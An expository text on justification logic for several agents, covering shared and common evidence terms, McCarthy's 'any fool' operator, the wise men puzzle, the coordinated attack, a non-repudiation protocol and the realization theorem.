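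With several agents, the effect of discarding evidence also depends on how the evidence was passed on. Suppose x is a webcam picture of sunshine in Bern, and agent 2 has both verified agent 1's evidence x and converted it into its own evidence. Agent 1 then discovers that the camera has been showing yesterday's pictures and discards x. Agent 2's verification !₁²x was evidence for [x]_1 F, which is now false, so by factivity !₁²x can no longer be evidence for it. But ↑₁²x is evidence for F, and if it is sunny in Bern today, the conversion axiom does not require agent 2 to give it up, so agent 2 may keep it unless someone tells agent 2 about the camera.

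## Evidence that every agent accepts

Artemov's account of common knowledge, presented in a 2004 technical report and in *Justified common knowledge* (2006), starts from evidence that the whole group already accepts, so it has no operations for transferring evidence between agents. Such operations are needed when each agent has separate evidence, because a webcam picture seen by an agent in Bern does not support anything for an agent in Calgary until it is transferred.

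Suppose that the agents in Bern and Calgary both follow the bulletins of one weather service. Each agent i has an ordinary knowledge operator K_i, and the group has a single stock of evidence terms. Here t:F, without an agent's name, means that t is evidence for F that everybody accepts. The terms obey the axioms of LP, and a bridge axiom connects them to each agent i:

> t:F → K_i F

The axiom is a strong assumption, because if t is a bulletin in the stock, even an agent who never reads bulletins knows what t supports. The same holds for very long terms, so every agent also knows whatever anyone could work out from the bulletins. The account therefore suits agents who reason perfectly and evidence that has already reached everybody, such as a loudspeaker announcement.

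### From one bulletin to every level

The bridge axiom by itself gives only mutual knowledge, E F. Inspection supplies the higher levels. Let i and j be any two agents, or the same agent twice:

1. t:F → K_j F, bridge axiom
2. t:F → !t:(t:F), inspection
3. !t:(t:F) → K_i(t:F), bridge axiom for the term !t
4. t:F → K_i(t:F), from 2 and 3
5. K_i(t:F) → K_i K_j F, from 1 by necessitation and distribution
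6. t:F → K_i K_j F, from 4 and 5

Since i and j were arbitrary, t:F implies E E F. Replacing line 1 with line 6 and repeating the last two steps gives t:F → K_h K_i K_j F for any third agent h. Each further round adds one more operator. The derivation relies mainly on the principle in line 4 that whenever the group has shared evidence for F, every agent knows that it does.

The formula K_i K_j F still leaves out the individual agents' reasons. Antonakos (2013), in *Forms of Generic Common Knowledge*, replaces the knowledge operators with terms as well. All agents use the same terms, and the bridge axiom becomes t:F → [t]_i F, so shared evidence is also each agent's own evidence. If c is shared evidence for the axiom t:F → [t]_j F, then t:F implies

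> [c·!t]_i([t]_j F)

When t is shared evidence for F, agent i's reason for thinking that agent j has evidence for F consists of !t, a check that t is evidence for F, and c, the general principle that every agent accepts shared evidence. An agent may also have private evidence.

### The operator J and "any fool"

We get a simpler logic if we replace every shared term in a formula with a single operator, J, which is unrelated to the logic J. J F means that there is shared evidence for F, without specifying which evidence. The operator satisfies the laws of S4, and the bridge axiom becomes J F → K_i F. The derivation above still works with J in place of t and !t. Artemov also proved that the J's in any theorem of this logic can be replaced with suitable terms.

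The computer scientist John McCarthy had arrived at the same operator by another route. In *Modal Knowledge Axioms and Their Translation to First Order Logic* (1981), he recalls that he devised his axioms around 1960 and developed them further with Masahiko Sato and others after a 1975 seminar in Kyoto. *An Axiomatization of Knowledge and the Example of the Wise Man Puzzle* (1975), a memo from that December, already includes an individual called FOOL. McCarthy, Sato and two colleagues then wrote *On the Model Theory of Knowledge* (1977), which appeared as a technical report in 1978. They wanted computer programs to represent who knows what. For example, a program that arranges trips must represent that travel agents know who knows which hotels have rooms.

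Their system treats "any fool" as one more person, whose knowledge is the least that anyone in the group has. Write O F for "any fool knows F". The characteristic axiom implies

> O F → O K_i F

By axiom, if any fool knows F, then any fool knows that agent i knows F (O F → O K_i F). The fool is a person, and people can know only what is true, so O K_i F implies K_i F. Together these give the bridge principle O F → K_i F. Applying the axiom again, to O K_i F, gives O K_j K_i F, and repeating this step gives each further level of nested knowledge.

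Antonakos proves that McCarthy's systems and the corresponding logics with J have the same theorems if J replaces O. The two operators have very different intended readings, since O describes the least informed member of the group and J describes a source of proofs that everybody trusts. Artemov later suggested the name *generic common knowledge* for any notion that implies every level of "everybody knows that everybody knows" but need not be equivalent to all the levels together.

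### A wider accessibility relation

Models for this logic have an accessibility relation for each agent and another, R, for shared evidence. R is reflexive and transitive, and it contains every agent's relation. J F is true at a world w if F is true at every world accessible from w through R. For t:F to be true at w, t must also be admissible evidence for F at w.

R must contain the agents' relations for the bridge axiom to hold. If agent i could access a world not accessible through R, F might be false there even though J F was true, and agent i would then not know F.

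Because R is transitive, it also contains every chain of steps along the agents' relations. Common knowledge, C F, requires F to be true in all the worlds those chains reach, so C F is true whenever J F is. But R may also lead to other worlds, and if F is false in one of them, J F is false even if C F is true.

Suppose a model has two worlds, w and v, and F is "it is sunny in Bern", which is true at w and false at v. At w the two agents are on their video call, looking at the sunshine, so neither can access v from w, or w from v. But the weather service has issued no bulletin about today, so the shared evidence doesn't rule out v. R therefore leads from w to v, and also from each world to itself.

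F is common knowledge at w, since no chain of the agents' steps leads from w to any other world. J F is false at w, because R leads from w to v, where F is false. For the same reason, t:F is false at w for every term t, whatever the evidence function.

The same model shows that J lacks the induction principle. For common knowledge, one can state that principle as an axiom:

> F ∧ C(F → E F) → C F

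If F is true, and it is common knowledge that everybody knows F whenever F is true, then F is common knowledge. This principle fails when J replaces C. F, the statement that the sun is shining, is true at w. F → E F is true at w because everybody knows F there, and at v because F is false there. J(F → E F) is therefore true at w but J F is not, so the group has shared evidence that the agents would notice sunshine but no shared evidence that the sun is shining.

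### Fewer laws, a stronger claim

J obeys fewer laws than C, but J F is a stronger claim than C F. Antonakos combines both operators in one logic, where J F → C F is a theorem but its converse is not. The proof uses the induction principle for C, which applies because shared evidence for F implies that everybody knows F and that everybody knows there is such evidence.

The finite levels would not have been enough by themselves, because a proof can use only finitely many of them and no finite number implies C F. For example, in a row of worlds numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, agent 2 cannot tell world 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, agent 1 cannot tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5, and the pattern continues. F is true at the first four worlds only. At world 1, E E E F is true, because three steps lead no further than world 4. But a fourth step leads to world 5, so F is not common knowledge. If F is instead true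 at the first n worlds for some larger n, more levels hold at world 1, but C F still fails.

J F and C F both solve the fixed-point equation for common knowledge, X ↔ E(F ∧ X), and C F is the weakest solution. *Justifications for Common Knowledge* (Bucheli, Kuznets and Studer, 2011) describes McCarthy's notion as an arbitrary solution. In a given model, the agents' relations determine C completely, but the modeller can choose among several relations for J. The smallest links only worlds joined by a chain of the agents' steps, and it makes J coincide with C. The largest connects every world to every other and gives what Antonakos calls universal knowledge, which she describes as the least fixed point. Strictly, a contradiction is an even stronger solution, but no accessibility relation produces an operator that is always false.

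Artemov has argued that a public announcement of a simple fact produces universal knowledge. In the usual treatment, the announcement removes every world where the fact fails, so the fact holds at all remaining worlds, including those that no chain of the agents' accessibility steps reaches.

### The three wise men

McCarthy tested his axioms on a puzzle. A king paints a white spot on the forehead of each of three wise men and tells them that at least one spot is white. Each can see the other two spots but not his own. The king asks them in turn whether they know the colour of their spot. The first two say no, and the third says that his is white.

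Let P₁, P₂ and P₃ mean that the first, second and third man's spot is white. If everybody hears the king and the answers, we can use these premises:

- The king's announcement: J(P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ P₃)
- What the first man can see: J(¬P₂ → K₁¬P₂) and J(¬P₃ → K₁¬P₃)
- What the second man can see: J(¬P₃ → K₂¬P₃)
- The two answers: J(¬K₁P₁) and J(¬K₂P₂)

The third man's conclusion follows in seven steps:

1. J K₁(P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ P₃), from the announcement by introspection and the bridge axiom
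2. J(¬P₂ ∧ ¬P₃ → K₁P₁), from 1 and what the first man can see
3. J(P₂ ∨ P₃), from 2 and the first answer
4. J K₂(P₂ ∨ P₃), from 3 in the same way as 1
5. J(¬P₃ → K₂P₂), from 4 and what the second man can see
6. J P₃, from 5 and the second answer
7. K₃P₃, from 6 by the bridge axiom

The argument does not use induction at any step. If the first man had seen two black spots, he would have known that his own was white. Since he didn't know, at least one of the other two spots is white. Knowing this, the second man would have known his own colour if he had seen a black spot on the third man.

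The proof also doesn't use the fact that all three spots are white. The men don't share that fact, and applying necessitation to it would wrongly imply that every man knows his own spot is white. McCarthy left the necessitation rule out of his system because he wanted the system to handle ordinary facts as well as logical truths. Antonakos keeps the rule for theorems and points out that in puzzles like this one it is also safe to apply it to consequences of the premises, because every premise already begins with J.

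The first two answers are premises here, although a full solution would explain why the first two men do not know their colours. McCarthy delayed publication because his axioms could not prove this. *A Study of Kripke-type Models for Some Modal Logics* (Sato 1977) gave possible-worlds models for the axioms, which can be used to show in some cases that a person does not know something. Replacing J with C would not solve the problem, because the induction principle does not limit what the men know at the start either.

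### When shared evidence can replace common knowledge

The wise men are an instance of a general result, which Antonakos calls limited conservativity. Let F, G and H be formulas that contain neither C nor J. They may contain the operators K_i. Then:

> H ∧ C F → G is a theorem of the logic with C if and only if H ∧ J F → G is a theorem of the logic with J.

The result holds whether the agents' knowledge obeys T, S4 or S5. In the puzzle, F is the conjunction of everything that follows J in the premises, G is K₃P₃, and H is unnecessary. The theorem implies that anyone who solved the puzzle with common knowledge could have solved it with J.

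C obeys all the laws of J, so replacing J with C turns any proof in the logic with J into a proof in the logic with C. Conversely, suppose that the logic with J does not prove H ∧ J F → G. By completeness, some model has a world where H and J F are true and G is false. Since J F implies C F, C F is also true there. H and G do not contain J or C, so their truth values depend only on the agents' relations. The same world is therefore a counterexample to H ∧ C F → G, so the logic with C does not prove that formula.

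The full theorem covers every formula in which C occurs only negatively, meaning that each C lies inside an odd number of negations after rewriting every A → B as ¬A ∨ B. In practice, common knowledge can be an assumption in a proof but not its conclusion. Antonakos notes that this limit is tight in a sense, because the induction axiom has only one positive occurrence of C, in its conclusion, and already fails for J.

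Within the limit, J is easier to work with because its logics have proof systems without the cut rule, a rule that lets a proof use intermediate formulas unrelated to its conclusion. The known ways of eliminating that rule for C are less satisfactory. In 2005, Yegor Bryukhov used this advantage of J to build an automated theorem prover for J with S4 agents.

J is not enough to establish common knowledge. On the video call, the induction principle implies that the sunshine is common knowledge, even without a bulletin. With J, one would have to assume that the shared stock already contains evidence of the sunshine, which it doesn't in the two-world model.

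However, J can replace C in a proof that something is *not* common knowledge. If G is a contradiction, the theorem implies that a premise H without C or J rules out C F exactly when it rules out J F. For example, the premise that agent 1 does not know that agent 2 knows F rules out both. But C F can be true when J F is false. On the video call, J F is false because there is no bulletin, but the sunshine is still common knowledge.

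## Evidence for common knowledge built by induction

On the video call, the sunshine becomes common knowledge by induction, without a shared stock of evidence. Bucheli and colleagues introduced LP_h^C, a logic with evidence terms for this kind of common knowledge, in *Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge* (2010), and published the full account in 2011. LP_h^C extends LP_h, in which each of h agents has separate evidence, with terms for mutual and common knowledge. Bucheli and colleagues intended [t]_C F as the counterpart of C F, whereas Artemov's shared evidence corresponds to the operator J.

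### A finite term for an endless list

Since common knowledge of F has infinitely many levels, we can picture evidence for it as an infinite list. The first item is everybody's evidence for F, the second is everybody's evidence that everybody has evidence for F, and so on. A term is finite, so it cannot contain all the items, but it can describe how to produce them.

LP_h^C has separate terms for each agent, for mutual knowledge and for common knowledge. Five operations connect them:

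| Term | What it is | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨t₁,…,t_h⟩ | a tuple with one piece of evidence from each agent | [t₁]_1 F ∧ … ∧ [t_h]_h F → [⟨t₁,…,t_h⟩]_E F |
| π_i t | agent i's part of the mutual evidence t | [t]_E F → [π_i t]_i F |
| head(t) | the first item on the list t | [t]_C F → [head(t)]_E F |
| tail(t) | the rest of the list | [t]_C F → [tail(t)]_E([t]_C F) |
| ind(t,s) | a list produced by repeating one step | F ∧ [t]_C(F → [s]_E F) → [ind(t,s)]_C F |

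The names "head" and "tail" come from Bucheli's 2012 thesis. The earlier papers use ccl₁ and ccl₂, short for "co-closure". In each item on the list after the first, everybody has evidence for the previous item, which is why tail(t) is mutual evidence for [t]_C F itself.

Agents' terms also obey all the axioms of LP, and common-knowledge terms also obey the axioms for application and sum. Mutual-knowledge terms obey only the axioms in the table. One could replace them by writing out every agent's evidence separately, but the formulas would become very long.

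Each kind of term has its own variables and constants. In the standard constant specification, every common-knowledge constant is evidence for every axiom, so the logic is common knowledge.

### The video call as a term

Let F be "it is sunny in Bern" and let V be "both agents are on the call, watching the street in Bern". S is the conjunction F∧V. What agent 1 sees during the call is x₁ and what agent 2 sees is x₂, so the tuple s = ⟨x₁,x₂⟩ combines their views. Suppose that the agents also have common evidence t that whenever S is true, s is everybody's evidence for S. Then:

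1. S, assumption
2. [t]_C(S → [s]_E S), assumption
3. [ind(t,s)]_C S, from 1 and 2 by induction
4. [c]_C(S → F), from the constant specification
5. [c·ind(t,s)]_C F, from 3 and 4 by application

The final term contains both agents' views and t, their common understanding of how a video call works. If they had heard the weather over a loudspeaker instead, the term would be different but C F would be the same.

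The second assumption already contains common evidence, so induction does not create common evidence from individual evidence alone. If S → [s]_E S is a theorem, internalization produces a suitable t. But it is not a theorem that people on a video call can see each other. The agents need common evidence for this from another source, such as long experience with calls, and the logic does not explain how they acquired it.

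The assumption also requires the same s to work wherever S is true. This is natural on a call, where the two views stay the same at every level of "everybody knows". If each level depended on different evidence, the axiom would not apply.

### What agents can get out of common evidence

If t is common evidence for F, then head(t) is a tuple of the agents' individual evidence, and π_i head(t) is agent i's part of it:

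> [t]_C F → [π_i head(t)]_i F

Since agents' evidence is factive, F is true. Common evidence is therefore factive too, without an axiom to that effect.

To get the second item on the list, we need application for mutual evidence. We can define it agent by agent, so that with two agents s·s′ is ⟨π₁s·π₁s′, π₂s·π₂s′⟩. (Sum works in the same way.) Let c be common evidence for the head axiom, [t]_C F → [head(t)]_E F. Then head(c) is mutual evidence for this axiom, and tail(t) is mutual evidence for [t]_C F. Applying one to the other gives

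> [head(c)·tail(t)]_E([head(t)]_E F)

Everybody now has evidence that everybody has evidence for F, and similar terms give the later items.

Inspection for common evidence also follows from the other axioms. The trick is to use induction on the formula [t]_C F instead of F. Let d be a constant for the tail axiom:

1. [t]_C F, assumption
2. [d]_C([t]_C F → [tail(t)]_E([t]_C F)), from the constant specification
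3. [ind(d,tail(t))]_C([t]_C F), from 1 and 2 by induction

So ind(d,tail(t)) can serve as !t. The derivation does not use the agents' own inspection operations. Bucheli's thesis shows that common evidence has inspection even in logics where individual agents lack it.

Mutual evidence does not have inspection. Suppose that it did, and that [s]_E F always implied [!s]_E([s]_E F). Replacing the terms in any theorem of LP_h^C with the corresponding operators gives a theorem of the ordinary logic of common knowledge. Here it would give E F → E E F, which is not a theorem. (Whether one can always go in the other direction, from operators to terms, is a harder question, which Bucheli and colleagues left unanswered.)

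In the earlier webcam example, let x be agent 1's view from the window in Bern and y be agent 2's webcam picture. The tuple ⟨x,y⟩ is mutual evidence for F. Agent 1 can inspect x and agent 2 can inspect y, but inspecting the tuple would require agent 1 to have evidence about y, and agent 1 does not even know that agent 2 has found a webcam.

### Why the induction axiom is sound

The models are Fitting models with a reflexive and transitive accessibility relation for each agent. The formula [t]_E F is true at a world w if t is admissible mutual evidence for F at w and F is true at every world that some agent can access from w. The formula [t]_C F is true at w if t is admissible common evidence for F at w and F is true at every world that can be reached from w in finitely many steps, each along some agent's accessibility relation.

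The evidence function has a condition for each operation. For induction, if s is admissible mutual evidence for F, and t is admissible common evidence for F → [s]_E F, then ind(t,s) must be admissible common evidence for F. Common evidence must also remain admissible at every world that the agents' steps reach, because otherwise the tail axiom could fail.

Suppose F and [t]_C(F → [s]_E F) are both true at w. Since w is accessible from itself, F → [s]_E F is true at w, and so is [s]_E F. Hence ind(t,s) is admissible common evidence for F at w.

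We still have to show that F is true at the end of every chain. F is true at every world one step from w, because [s]_E F is true at w. Now suppose that F is true at a world v at the end of a chain of n steps. The formula F → [s]_E F is also true at v, because t is common evidence for it at w. So [s]_E F is true at v, and F is therefore true at every world one step from v. F is then true at the end of every chain, by ordinary mathematical induction on the chain's length.

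The first part of this argument depends on w being accessible from itself. In a logic of belief it may not be, and then F could be true at w without anybody believing it, even if everybody believed that such things never go unnoticed. Bucheli's thesis covers twelve logics of knowledge and belief, and therefore uses a different axiom:

> [t]_C(F → [r]_E F) → ([s]_E F → [ind(t,s)]_C F)

This version starts from everybody's evidence for F instead of from the truth of F. The thesis also covers groups of agents, with an operation that turns a group's common evidence into common evidence for any of its subgroups.

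Common belief can lack a property that every agent's beliefs have. Suppose that each agent has negative introspection, so that an agent who does not believe a claim believes that they do not believe it. Agent 1 is certain that they are in a world where F is common belief, and agent 2 is certain that they are in a world where F is false. Both are wrong about which world they are in. In the actual world, F is not common belief, since agent 2 does not believe it. But this fact is not common belief either, because agent 1 believes that F is common belief. If the agents' evidence is factive as well, such cases cannot arise, and the thesis constructs a negative introspection operation for common evidence.

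### Evidence at every level but no common evidence

For any constant specification, the theorems of LP_h^C are exactly the formulas true at every world of every model that meets the specification. The proof is easier than for the ordinary logic of common knowledge. Both proofs start with a large model whose worlds are maximal consistent sets of formulas, meaning consistent sets to which no other formula can be added without contradiction. They then have to show that a formula is true at a world exactly when it belongs to the set that makes up that world.

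In the ordinary logic, the difficulty is with C F. If C F does not belong to a world's set, one needs a chain of steps from that world to one where F is false, and the large model may not contain such a chain. With terms, one can define t to be admissible common evidence for F at a world only if [t]_C F belongs to that world's set. If it does not, the formula is false there because t is not admissible, and no chain is needed. Bucheli and colleagues count this as an advantage of evidence terms.

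The same construction produces a surprising kind of world. Let P be a sentence letter, and suppose that there are at least two agents. Consider the following infinite set of formulas:

- [s₁]_E P, [s₂]_E([s₁]_E P), [s₃]_E([s₂]_E([s₁]_E P)) and so on, for all mutual-evidence terms s₁, s₂, s₃, …
- ¬[t]_C P, for every common-evidence term t.

The set is consistent. A derivation of a contradiction could use only finitely many of its formulas, and so only finitely many levels, say m. But these formulas are all true at world 1 in a row of worlds like the one in the previous section, if P is true only at the first m+1 worlds and every term is admissible evidence for every formula.

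By completeness, some model has a world where the whole set is true. The group there has evidence at every finite level, and P is true at the end of every chain of steps. In ordinary epistemic logic this would make P common knowledge. But [t]_C P is false for every t, because no term is admissible common evidence for P. (Bucheli and colleagues write that the corresponding set in ordinary epistemic logic has only infinite models. In fact it has none, since C P is true wherever every level holds.)

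The group has no common evidence that P → [s]_E P, for any s. If it had such evidence t, then ind(t,s) would be common evidence for P.

Someone who thinks common knowledge *is* the infinite list may see this as a defect, since the group seems to have everything common knowledge requires. One can reply that people get all the levels at once from a single situation, such as a call, and that ind(t,s) describes how. This reply explains convincingly how common knowledge usually arises, but it does not show that a group with the whole list and no rule for producing it would lack any knowledge. The group might lack only a finite record of its reasons.

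### Small models and old theorems

As with LP, every formula that is not a theorem is false in some single-world model. A single-world model can even make the whole infinite set above true, with evidence at every level but no common evidence.

Even in a model with a single world, the evidence function has to cover infinitely many terms, so one world alone does not give a method for deciding whether a formula is a theorem. Bucheli's thesis solves this by keeping only the evidence that the formula mentions and letting the conditions on evidence functions generate the rest. A computer can list these models and check each one, so it can search for a proof and a counterexample at the same time, and one of the searches must succeed.

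LP_h^C is therefore decidable if the constant specification is decidable and *schematic*, meaning that a constant that is evidence for one instance of an axiom is evidence for all its instances. The thesis does not determine how long the computation takes. Its method does not cover negative introspection, where ?t is evidence for ¬[t]_i F only if t is *not* evidence for F. Adding evidence can then remove the grounds for other evidence, so one cannot build the evidence function step by step.

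The new terms add no theorems about individual agents, since every theorem of LP_h^C that contains only terms of LP_h is already a theorem of LP_h. To show this, Bucheli and colleagues take a derivation in LP_h^C and delete every term that contains a part for mutual or common evidence, so that [t]_C F becomes F. The head axiom becomes F → F, and induction becomes F ∧ (F → F) → F. With two agents, the tuple axiom becomes [t₁]_1 F ∧ [t₂]_2 F → F, which follows from factivity. The constants need care because deleting terms can turn an axiom into a theorem that is not itself an axiom.

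This proof relies on factivity, and the thesis leaves the question open for logics of belief. The answer is not obvious, because adding an operation can make formulas that don't contain it inconsistent. For example, if a single agent's evidence never supports a contradiction but may otherwise mislead, x:P and y:¬(x:P) can both be true without inspection. Adding inspection rules this out, because !x is then evidence for x:P, which makes y·!x evidence for ⊥. Bucheli suspects that keeping agents' terms separate from common-evidence terms prevents a similar problem in the logics for several agents.

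### Two generals and a lost message

Bucheli and colleagues apply LP_h^C to the coordinated attack, a standard problem about common knowledge. Generals G and H lead two divisions of an army that are in different places and can win only by attacking at the same time. Their messages may get lost. G sends H a message m₁ with the time of the attack. Let del be "the message with the time of the attack has been delivered". If H trusts the signature, the message itself is evidence that it has arrived, so [m₁]_H del is true.

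G does not know this yet, so H sends an acknowledgement, m₂. If it arrives, then [m₂]_G([m₁]_H del) is true. But H does not know whether m₂ has arrived, so G has to acknowledge it. However many messages arrive, the sender of the last one does not know whether it arrived.

To see why this prevents an attack, let att be "both generals attack". Assume that the generals have common evidence t for att → [s]_E att, since neither will attack without evidence that both are attacking. Assume also that they have common evidence r for att → del, since neither will attack unless the message has been delivered. Two steps lead to the conclusion:

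1. att → [ind(t,s)]_C att, from the first assumption by induction
2. att → [r·ind(t,s)]_C del, from 1 and the second assumption by application

So if the generals have no common evidence of delivery, they do not attack. Bucheli and colleagues give two models in which the generals have no such evidence.

The first is the classical case, in which a message may have been lost. It has four worlds, and del is true at all of them except world 3. The following descriptions are one way to fill in the story:

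- **World 0**, the actual world: both messages have arrived. H cannot rule out world 1.
- **World 1**: the acknowledgement got lost. G cannot rule out world 2.
- **World 2**: a messenger has brought m₁ to H's camp, but H has not read it. H cannot rule out world 3.
- **World 3**: m₁ never arrived.

At world 0, [m₁]_H del and [m₂]_G([m₁]_H del) are both true. But H has no evidence for the second formula, because it is false at world 1, where G considers it possible that H has not read the message. The chain from world 0 through worlds 1 and 2 ends at world 3, where del is false, so [t]_C del is false at world 0 for every t. The argument would also work without world 2 if G could access world 3 directly from world 1.

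### Certain delivery and missing evidence

The second model has a single world w, where del is true. Neither general considers it possible that the message got lost, so in ordinary epistemic logic its delivery would be common knowledge. As before, m₁ is H's evidence for del, and m₂ is G's evidence for [m₁]_H del. Beyond that, terms are admissible evidence only where the conditions on evidence functions require it.

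No term is common evidence for del in this model. If the two messages were enough to make some t common evidence for del, the following would be a theorem:

> [m₁]_H del ∧ [m₂]_G([m₁]_H del) → [t]_C del

Replacing the terms with operators would then make K_H del ∧ K_G K_H del → C del a theorem too, but it is false at world 0 of the first model. So for every t, some evidence function includes both messages' evidence and does not make t common evidence for del. The smallest such function, the one at w, therefore does not make t common evidence for del either. If we add common evidence for the two assumptions about attacking, the same argument shows that there is still no common evidence of delivery, and the generals do not attack.

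Bucheli and colleagues illustrate missing evidence with an acknowledgement that lacks H's signature. G receives it but does not accept it as evidence that H got the message. Less evidence is missing in the one-world model, where G accepts m₂ and only the higher levels are missing. Representing the unsigned acknowledgement would also require removing G's evidence for [m₁]_H del.

In the first model, the generals need a more reliable way of sending messages, but better messengers would make no difference in the second, where every message arrives.

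Oddly, however, the generals in the second model are certain that the message has arrived, certain that they are both certain, and so on, without the corresponding evidence. They hold back only because the first assumption requires evidence that both are attacking. If it required only that both know this, in the sense of K_i, the missing evidence would not prevent an attack. The model is therefore most useful where people must be able to produce their reasons, as when an officer has to check a signature before acting on an order.

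Both models also leave out time. The messages appear as terms, but no formula expresses that G sent one before H sent the other. *Temporal Justification Logic* (Bucheli, Ghari and Studer, 2017) combines several agents' evidence with operators such as "next" and "until", but has no terms for common evidence.

### Sending evidence instead of facts

A term can describe an infinite list, but sending the generals such a term does not solve their problem. Suppose that t is common evidence for some claim and each general receives a copy. Neither knows whether the other has received one, so the same problem arises again. As Bucheli and colleagues point out, some forms of communication cannot create common knowledge, whatever the messages contain.

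A public announcement can create common knowledge. When Jan Plaza analysed the muddy children puzzle in 1989, he had to assume that announcements are true and that everybody trusts them. If the speaker announces an evidence term along with the claim, listeners who can check that kind of evidence do not have to take the speaker's word for it.

Yavorskaya's verification operation goes further. If two agents can verify each other's evidence, whatever either of them knows is common knowledge, and adding the operation to LP_h^C makes it possible to construct the common evidence:

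1. If x is agent 1's evidence for F, agent 1 can inspect it and agent 2 can verify it. So [x]_1 F implies [⟨!x, !₁²x⟩]_E([x]_1 F).
2. This implication is a theorem, so internalization provides common evidence r for it.
3. By induction, ind(r,⟨!x, !₁²x⟩) is common evidence for [x]_1 F.
4. Let c be common evidence for [x]_1 F → F. Then c·ind(r,⟨!x, !₁²x⟩) is common evidence for F.

The term shows how agent 1's private evidence x became common evidence. But the result depends on communication that is immediate and never fails. The generals lack such communication, so adding the operation to their logic would remove the problem by assumption.

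### Signatures that convince a judge

Sometimes two parties do not need common knowledge, but only evidence that would convince someone else. Studer, in *An application of justification logic to protocol verification*, examines such a case. Ann wants to send Bob a message M so that she cannot later deny sending it and he cannot later deny receiving it. If she simply sends it, Bob can read it and refuse to give her a receipt. Jianying Zhou and Dieter Gollmann designed a procedure that avoids this:

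1. Ann encrypts M and sends Bob the encrypted text, N.
2. Bob sends back a receipt, R.
3. Ann sends the key, Y, to a trusted third party, who publishes it.
4. Bob gets the key and decrypts the message.
5. Ann checks that the key is available, so she knows that Bob can read the message.

Neither party should gain anything by stopping early. The procedure assumes no connection is permanently broken, so both can eventually get the published key.

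Studer does not use LP_h^C but a separate logic with two kinds of assertion. One is about what people believe or see. The other, which we can write [t]_says-Ann F, means that Ann said F and that t is checkable evidence of this, such as a message with her signature. There is no factivity, since people can say and believe false things. Anybody can check a signature, and for a judge this gives the axiom

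> [t]_says-Ann F → [!t]_judge([t]_says-Ann F)

Suppose that Ann denies having sent M. Bob gives the judge n, Ann's signed message containing N, and the third party provides k, a signed message containing the key Y. The judge can reason as follows:

1. [!n]_judge([n]_says-Ann N), by checking Ann's signature
2. [!k]_judge([k]_says-Third Y), by checking the third party's signature
3. [a·!k]_judge([p(k)]_says-Ann Y), from 2, because the third party publishes only what Ann has sent
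4. [v]_judge([w]_says-Ann M), from 1 and 3, because N and Y together give M

In line 3, a is the judge's evidence for the rule about the third party, and p(k) is the evidence that Ann sent the key. The terms v and w combine the evidence from the earlier lines with the rule that N and Y give M. A similar argument starts from Bob's receipt and shows that he received M.

The terms record which signatures the judge checked. In line 3, !k shows that the judge relied on the third party's signature. The judge could instead have first used the rule to infer that Ann sent the key, and then checked her signature on it. The evidence would then be !p(k) rather than a·!k, but the conclusion would be the same.

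Ann and Bob avoid the generals' endless acknowledgements because each only has to be able to convince the judge. The rules of the procedure must still be common belief, but Studer expresses this without terms for common evidence. His constant specification gives each agent evidence for the rules, evidence that the other agents have such evidence, and so on, in chains of any finite length.

Although the derivation is correct, people have found attacks on procedures like this. Studer traces one weakness to the rule that Bob must have received N if he signed the receipt R. Nothing in the formulas connects R to N, so Ann might show the judge a receipt for a different message. An actual system has to guarantee this connection, which the proof only assumes.

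The logic also assumes that everything anybody says is signed and that everybody can check every signature. In practice, the third party might remove Ann's signature before publishing the key, and then the judge would have no signature to check. Studer suggests marking each term with the signature it carries, so that the logic can distinguish a key with Ann's signature from one without it.

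## Which theorems about knowledge can be given evidence terms

Removing evidence terms from a theorem is easier than adding them. With a single agent, let □F stand for K_i F. The *forgetful projection* of a formula replaces every term with □, so x:P → !x:(x:P) becomes □P → □□P. The projection of any theorem of LP is a theorem of S4. Application, factivity and inspection become the axioms of S4, both sum axioms become □F → □F, and an entry c:A in the constant specification becomes □A, which follows from the axiom A by necessitation.

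Conversely, every theorem of S4 is the projection of some theorem of LP. This is the *realization theorem*. The choice of terms matters, because x:P → x:P and x:P → y:P both project to □P → □P, but only the first is a theorem of LP. Artemov's proof includes a procedure for finding suitable terms.

### Reading the terms off a proof

The procedure treats negative and positive occurrences of □ differently. An occurrence is *negative* if it lies in the left-hand side of an odd number of implications, counting ¬F as F → ⊥, and *positive* otherwise. In □P → □□P, the first □ is negative and the other two are positive. A negative □ stands for evidence that we assume, and a positive □ for evidence that we have to construct. In a *normal* realization, as defined in *Justification Logic for Intuitionistic Modal Logic (Extended Technical Report)* (Marin and Padhiar, 2025), every negative □ becomes a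 separate variable.

The procedure starts from a proof in a sequent calculus. Each line of such a proof has the form Γ ⇒ Δ, which means that if all the formulas in Γ are true, at least one formula in Δ is true. The proof must not use the cut rule. Every formula in it is then part of the final theorem, so we can trace each □ in the proof to a particular □ in the theorem. There are four steps:

1. Replace each negative □ with its own variable.
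2. Put a placeholder in front of each formula that follows a positive □.
3. Go through the proof from its starting points to the theorem. Most rules do not affect the terms. The important rule introduces a positive □, by passing from □A₁, …, □Aₙ ⇒ B to □A₁, …, □Aₙ ⇒ □B. By this point we can derive B from x₁:A₁, …, xₙ:Aₙ. Internalization turns the derivation into a term for B built from x₁, …, xₙ.
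4. If several branches of the proof introduce the same □, add up their terms. Then put the result in place of the placeholder everywhere.

A cut would disrupt this procedure. The cut rule joins a branch that proves a formula to a branch that assumes it, and then deletes the formula. A □ in that formula would be positive in one branch and negative in the other, so it would have to become both a constructed term and a new variable.

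As an example, take the theorem □P ∨ □Q → □(□P ∨ □Q). If someone knows that it is sunny in Bern or knows that it is sunny in Calgary, they know that they know one or the other. The two □s on the left are negative and become x and y. The three on the right are positive. The proof has one branch for □P and one for □Q. In the first branch:

1. x:P, assumption
2. !x:(x:P), from 1 by inspection
3. a:(x:P → x:P ∨ y:Q), by internalization
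4. (a·!x):(x:P ∨ y:Q), from 3 and 2 by application

This branch starts from □P ⇒ □P, so the □ before P on the right also becomes x. Any term would do in front of Q here, so we can choose y, which the second branch requires. (A proof that started from P ⇒ P would lead to longer terms.) In the second branch, b is evidence for y:Q → x:P ∨ y:Q, and the same steps give b·!y. We now have two terms for the outer □, one for each case. Their sum works in both:

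> x:P ∨ y:Q → (a·!x + b·!y):(x:P ∨ y:Q)

S4 has no operation that corresponds to sum, but *Explicit Evidence Systems with Common Knowledge* describes it as an essential part of Artemov's proof.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all the common epistemic logics, including K, T, K4 and S5, have counterparts with evidence terms. For some of these logics, logicians have adapted the procedure to more elaborate cut-free systems, such as nested sequents, in which a sequent can contain other sequents.

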